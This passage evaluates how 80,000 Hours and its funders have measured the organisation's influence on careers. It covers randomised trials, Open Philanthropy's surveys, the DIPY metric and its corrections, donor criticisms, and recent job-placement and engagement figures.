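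Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both the calls and the course helped, though neither seemed to change people's attitudes. The calls appeared to help each participant slightly more, but they took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. The calls' effect on career plans was about as large as the course's, but it was not statistically significant. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

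Many people never answered the follow-up survey, and more of them were in the control groups. If people with no progress to report were especially likely to drop out of the control groups, the remaining members would look too successful, and the services would look less effective than they were. The services would look more effective than they were if the missing people had instead found good jobs elsewhere and lost interest in the survey. A commenter who had helped with the studies doubted that anyone could be confident the services had any effect.

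Animal Advocacy Careers also used LinkedIn to see what jobs people had 7.5 to 13 months after applying, and considered the results promising. This is better evidence than a survey because it does not depend on who responds or what they want the organisation to hear. However, judging whether a new job was an improvement was subjective, and most people had had little time to change jobs.

The trials show that an advice service can randomise its applicants, but they provide little evidence of how many AI safety careers 80,000 Hours has caused. The applicants wanted to help animals, and six months is less than half the average time that people advised by 80,000 Hours took to reach a rated-100 change. Only four of the 267 people it advised in 2014–2016 (1.5%) made such a change, so a trial with 68 people in the advised group would produce about one. If half of these changes would have happened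 anyway, a trial would need roughly 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At its 2024 rate of calls, 80,000 Hours would need more than two years to advise that many people.

### The funder's surveys

Open Philanthropy instead started with people who already seemed likely to do valuable work and asked how they had got there. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who were working on, or interested in working on, risks from AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future. It asked advisers in these fields to recommend people, and some of those advisers worked at organisations it was asking about. It invited 242 people, offering them $200 each, and 217 replied. The questions probably took about three hours to answer.

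Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. It asked people to name the four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact, without suggesting any, and also counted everything they mentioned while thinking of answers. It then showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, asked how much each had helped or hindered them, and asked which three had helped most. It scored the ratings as 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative points for harm. It also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to people whose careers it thought more valuable.

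Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists 80,000 Hours among the seven influences that did best across the measures. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. No influence, including 80,000 Hours, received more than 10% of the rating points. The best received only about 40 times as many points as the worst, although Open Philanthropy had thought a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the rest.

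Because these are shares of a fixed total, two organisations cannot both take full credit for the same person. But people's answers depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Local groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people named influences without a list, but fell to fourth or seventh when they were given one. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. It recommended largely ignoring its own high ranking, since the people answering knew that a major funder could see their names. Many of them may have hoped for its funding or already received it, which could also have led them to rate the other organisations it funded more favourably.

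Open Philanthropy also had to decide how to separate overlapping influences. When someone named coaching from 80,000 Hours as an influence, Open Philanthropy usually split the credit equally between the organisation and the coach. This makes sense for comparing people with organisations, but it understates the value of 80,000 Hours to a funder who pays the coach's salary.

The larger limitation is that the survey covered mostly success stories. It could not show how many people used the same services but never entered these fields, or lost interest in them because of the services. The shares also do not show how many of the 217 would have ended up in similar work without 80,000 Hours.

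The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 66 of them (20%) named 80,000 Hours among their four main influences when given no list to choose from. Only university groups were named more often, at 25%. Because respondents could name several influences, the 20% is not 80,000 Hours' share of the credit for these careers. If everyone named four, it received about 5% of all mentions.

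The 2023 sample was also less carefully chosen, and the funder found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruitment. Respondents knew who was asking, so they may have thought first of programmes that the funder supported. Their answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before 80,000 Hours put most of its effort into AI.

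## From DIPYs to job placements, 2019–2026

After the 2018 review, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people whose plan changes 80,000 Hours had rated most highly. She asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than staff had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the tracked changes by a factor of two. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of errors, lists this as the most important mistake staff discovered in 2019.

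By the end of 2018, staff had counted 21 changes rated 100 or more. When they rechecked their old ratings against a stricter standard, five of these failed. They decided they had been too quick to believe they had caused a "trajectory change", a lasting change of direction that would not have happened without them. This was especially true of people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement often help people switch careers.

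Cotra's correction could change whether 80,000 Hours had justified its costs. Measured in years of work, the benefits in the 2018 review were about 1.8 times the costs. Halving the benefits lowers that ratio to 0.9, slightly below break-even. Measured in dollars, the halved benefits are still 7 to 22 times the costs, but that estimate depends on valuations that staff already distrusted.

Staff found other faults in the points system. When they had only made a plan change happen sooner (a "speed-up"), they had not properly accounted for the skills and contacts the person would have gained before a later change. Many donors did not find the points useful, and staff often did not find them useful for setting priorities. During 2019, staff spent about one person-year building two replacements: a detailed study of the few "top plan changes" that they thought accounted for most of the value, and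 a quicker count of "criteria-based plan changes".

### How a DIPY works

Staff value top plan changes in DIPYs, or discounted, impact-adjusted peak years. A peak year is a year of work at the most productive stage of someone's career. Staff adjust it for how much good they think the work does, which depends heavily on the problem the person is working on. They also discount it, so work in the distant future counts for less than work done soon. To credit 80,000 Hours with any of these years, they have to estimate what the person would have done without it.

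This example uses invented numbers. A student goes into AI safety research at 24 and has 20 peak years, from 35 to 54. At a discount rate of 5% a year, they are worth about 7.7 years of peak work today. For simplicity, her role has a weight of 1, her old career would have been worth nothing by comparison, and she has 20 peak years no matter when she starts.

| What she would have done without 80,000 Hours | DIPYs added |
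|---|---|
| Never entered the field | 7.7 |
| Reached her peak three years later | 1.0 |
| Reached her peak one year later, after gaining useful skills elsewhere | 0.4 |

If staff think there is a 20% chance that she would never have entered the field and an 80% chance that she would have reached her peak a year later, the change is worth 1.8 DIPYs. If they raise the 20% to 40%, it is worth 3.3. A modest disagreement about one person's past nearly doubles the result, which is about the size of the error Cotra found.

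Under the points system, a difference like that could have moved the student up a bucket and multiplied her score by ten. DIPYs change more gradually, and people can argue separately about the delay, the discount rate and the value of the role. DIPYs are also measured in years of work, so staff can compare them with their own years of work without converting both into dollars.

Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation until late 2022, still did not want to rely on them. In a comment on *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023), he wrote that the DIPY was the closest he had come to a single measure that a charity could use as a business uses revenue, but that it had "major problems". The results arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Different staff often disagreed about a case, and the same person might judge it differently on another day. Most of the evidence came from people's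 answers to questions from 80,000 Hours' own staff. The case studies were confidential, so outsiders could not check them.

Mayer also thought that DIPYs captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and none of its side effects. One of these is its influence on the culture of effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours thought might matter more in the long run than the plan changes.

### The counts for 2020 and 2022

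In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 12 new top plan changes and removed an old one that no longer met the criteria. It also reported 188 criteria-based changes. Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, lowered his estimate from a year earlier of plan changes per staff member in 2018–2019 by 20%, and raised his estimate for 2016–2017.

Todd did not think 80,000 Hours had caused as many plan changes in 2018 or 2019 as in 2017, although its budget had grown. The points had also peaked in 2017, partly because staff gave one person a rating of 1000. But 2017 still looked like the best year under a stricter system, so that rating was probably not the whole explanation. Staff's leading theory was that their audience grew so fast from 2015 to 2017 that they reached many people who were ready to change careers and only needed to hear the arguments once.

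Criteria-based changes are much easier to count. In the 2022 user survey, a person had made one if they had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Under the 2014 and 2015 definitions, intending to change was enough.

Of the survey's 2,138 respondents, 1,021 said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 said that it had reduced it, often because they had become demoralised or had chosen a career that suited them badly. Staff identified 266 criteria-based changes. If each of those people had given the minimum answer of 30%, about 80 of the changes would have been due to 80,000 Hours. Staff read the responses and judged 19 of the changes to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive. The remaining two-thirds fell below that level.

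The survey did help 80,000 Hours decide to publish a new edition of its career guide. The organisation had stopped updating the guide in 2019 and marked its pages as out of date, because it thought a new series of articles would suit its audience better. But more than a quarter of the people who had discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021–2022 and made a criteria-based change mentioned the old guide as an influence. The new edition came out in 2023, and weekly time spent on the site rose by about 30% over the next six months.

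By then DIPYs had become less important. Staff had last analysed their top plan changes in 2020. In 2024 Arden Koehler, who had become head of the website team in 2020, wrote that DIPYs were only very rough estimates, because it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise and how many people had not responded. She added that staff did not put much weight on them.

### Influence, impact and harm

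Koehler was responding to a 2024 study of movement-building funding by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH). Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, had commissioned it to find out which kinds of work had too much money and which too little. CEARCH interviewed funders and other experts and surveyed people in effective altruism. It concluded that community building might be less valuable than other work unless the organisations doing it obtained outside checks on their cost-effectiveness that showed "impact and not just engagement".

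Koehler cited the DIPYs, the user survey and the funder's own surveys as evidence of impact. Joel Tan of CEARCH replied that he appreciated the idea behind the DIPY, but that the result depended above all on the adjustment for impact, since some causes may be many orders of magnitude more valuable than others. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous might give the student in the illustration a weight close to zero, while someone who thinks her work will speed up dangerous AI would give her a negative weight. A weight of −0.5 would turn her 7.7 DIPYs into −3.8, and stronger evidence that 80,000 Hours led her to this career would lower the total further.

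Another commenter, who had designed the evaluation system at Animal Advocacy Careers, said it had suffered from similar problems. He thought such figures were still worth having for internal decisions, even if outsiders rejected some of the ratings. That is reasonable for choosing between two AI programmes, because the weight for AI applies to both and largely cancels out, but the figures do not help a donor choose between 80,000 Hours and a charity that distributes malaria nets.

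A former donor made a broader criticism in the same discussion. He and his wife had been among the largest supporters of 80,000 Hours from 2014 to 2018. He accepted that the organisation had a tremendous influence on effective altruism, "but influence is not impact". He disagreed with its emphasis on AI, and said he had friends who had left very promising careers because people told them they would do more good in AI safety.

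The donor gave two made-up examples of the problem. Alice is giving part of her income to effective charities when 80,000 Hours persuades her that her career matters far more. She can't get any of the recommended jobs, and ends up neither donating nor doing the work. Bob leaves a cause where he already does good for an AI job that suits him less well, and can't clearly explain how his new work helps. The donor said he had met far more people like Alice and Bob in recent years, but acknowledged that his social circle might not be typical.

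The surveys would measure both cases badly. Alice has no new job or course to report, and she may have stopped reading the newsletter by the time the survey arrives. Bob's case would count as a criteria-based change, and he would probably tell staff that they had increased his impact.

The donor also reported an objection from people who agree that AI is the top priority. They believe 80,000 Hours is probably more responsible than any other organisation for the many people from effective altruism who now work on making AI systems more powerful. He did not hold this view and gave no figures for the number of people doing this work. He mentioned the objection to explain why even some donors who worry about AI decline to fund 80,000 Hours.

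Koehler agreed that people could reasonably take this position. She said she worried about it a lot and that 80,000 Hours might be wrong. The organisation thought that working at an AI company was sometimes a good idea, depending on the role and the person. It had asked people in the field, and some had advised against such work altogether. Koehler also accepted that 80,000 Hours might encourage some people to give up too much personal fit to work on a more pressing problem.

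David Moss responded to the donor's complaint about other causes with data from the EA Survey, a regular survey of people in effective altruism that he works on. Among people who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest priority rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the figures were 9.6% and 11.8%. Because 80,000 Hours brings in so many people, it was also the second most common source of those who rated global poverty highest, after personal contacts.

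These figures are good evidence that 80,000 Hours does not recruit only people who care about AI. But they come from late 2022, before it narrowed its focus, and they measure what people think is important rather than what they work on. Someone who gave global poverty the top rating might still work in AI. The figures also do not measure whether the people who went into AI are making it safer.

80,000 Hours has come to regret its influence in at least two known cases. Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and the advisee published work that they later feared might contribute to dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours also promoted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a model of earning to give until FTX collapsed in November 2022. It has since removed most references to him and changed how it vets such stories.

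### The turn to AI

80,000 Hours announced in early 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the announcement, it acknowledged that some people would disagree because they expected such AI to arrive at a different time or thought it less risky. It still describes itself as cause-neutral, since it would change its focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. The former donor had doubted this in 2024, because he expected that a staff member who stopped believing in the importance of AI would leave and the organisation would carry on as before. Koehler called this a good question and said she wanted to think about it more.

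The change also makes peak years a less natural unit. 80,000 Hours (2026) thinks AI will probably be able to do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and possibly much sooner. If AI can do safety research before the student in the illustration turns 35, she may have no peak years. Placing an experienced engineer in a safety team this year would be worth more by comparison. 80,000 Hours gave a similar reason for restarting its headhunting service in 2023, saying that programmes with quicker results had become more appealing. It had paused the service in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective than advising.

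The main text of 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives no total for DIPYs or plan changes. 80,000 Hours was not raising money at the time and considered not publishing a review. It warned that the short version it published was more positive than a longer one would have been. The 2019 review had 109 pages plus appendices, the 2020 review had 42 and the 2021–2022 review had 14. According to its *Organisational reviews*, 80,000 Hours now publishes short updates every six months instead.

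The recent reports mostly cover job placements and "lead metrics". Lead metrics are easily measured quantities, such as hours of engagement, that staff think come before plan changes.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
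| Hours of engagement | not available | 445,955 | 578,733 |

### Placements

By the time of the review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. The opportunities included volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It thought the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because some people report them late or never.

Staff later surveyed 91 organisations that recruit through the board and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers about their candidates, about 21% of top candidates had come from the board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, also reports that the board was sending these organisations more weak candidates than in 2024.

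An employer can often tell where an application came from, and has less reason to exaggerate than a grateful reader does. But it does not know whether the applicant would have seen the vacancy elsewhere, or how much better they will be than the next candidate. The placement counts do not adjust for either, so in this respect they are closer to the plain totals of 2015 than to DIPYs.

The headhunting figures do partly account for what would have happened without the search. From 2023 to mid-2025, staff carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. In each of the 15 placements from 2025, the employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by another route. This does not establish 80,000 Hours' claim that the roles probably would not have been filled otherwise, because the employer might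 have hired somebody else.

Each search used to take two to five hours, so a placement took about 100 hours of searching at most. In April 2025 staff introduced an automated system that needed as little as five minutes of human work, and they doubled their quarterly record to 100 searches. By the end of the year they were putting more effort into searches by people with AI assistance, because they had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. The database limits whom the searches can find. De Santis reported in August 2026 that about half the people hired for the roles staff had searched for had never been in it.

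### What engagement can miss

From 2022 to 2024, costs grew faster than engagement, so the cost per hour of engagement rose from about $15 to $18. This is a crude measure of efficiency, because the costs include advising and the job board but the hours do not. Engagement time in the first part of 2025 was more than double that for all of 2024, mostly because of videos. One 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had over five million views. An hour watching it counts the same as an hour reading about how to get a job in AI policy.

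80,000 Hours has already found that lead metrics can look good even when an investment is poor. It raised its marketing budget from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022, and its newsletter grew from about 171,000 subscribers at the end of 2021 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. In 2023 the head of marketing wrote that people who arrived through marketing seemed less inclined to use the advice, and that people took about two years on average to make an important career change after first hearing of the organisation.

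Over the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsoring YouTube channels. The results generally met or exceeded expectations until the second quarter of 2025, when an internal analysis found that the advertisements were not attracting enough promising users for the money. Staff then planned to cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million. The growth team's goal is now "long-run, impact-adjusted engagement", so staff again need a way to decide which users' engagement should count for more.

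The EA Survey results are more favourable. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, up from 51% in 2020 and more than for any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours, and only personal connections were mentioned more often. The survey is unlikely to include people who tried the movement and left, and respondents were again reporting influence.

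Coefficient Giving starts from the careers it wants more people to enter. Its 2023 survey would give a programme with millions of views no credit unless some of its viewers had entered or approached the field. But the survey answers are too old to show whether the videos or the automated searches are working.
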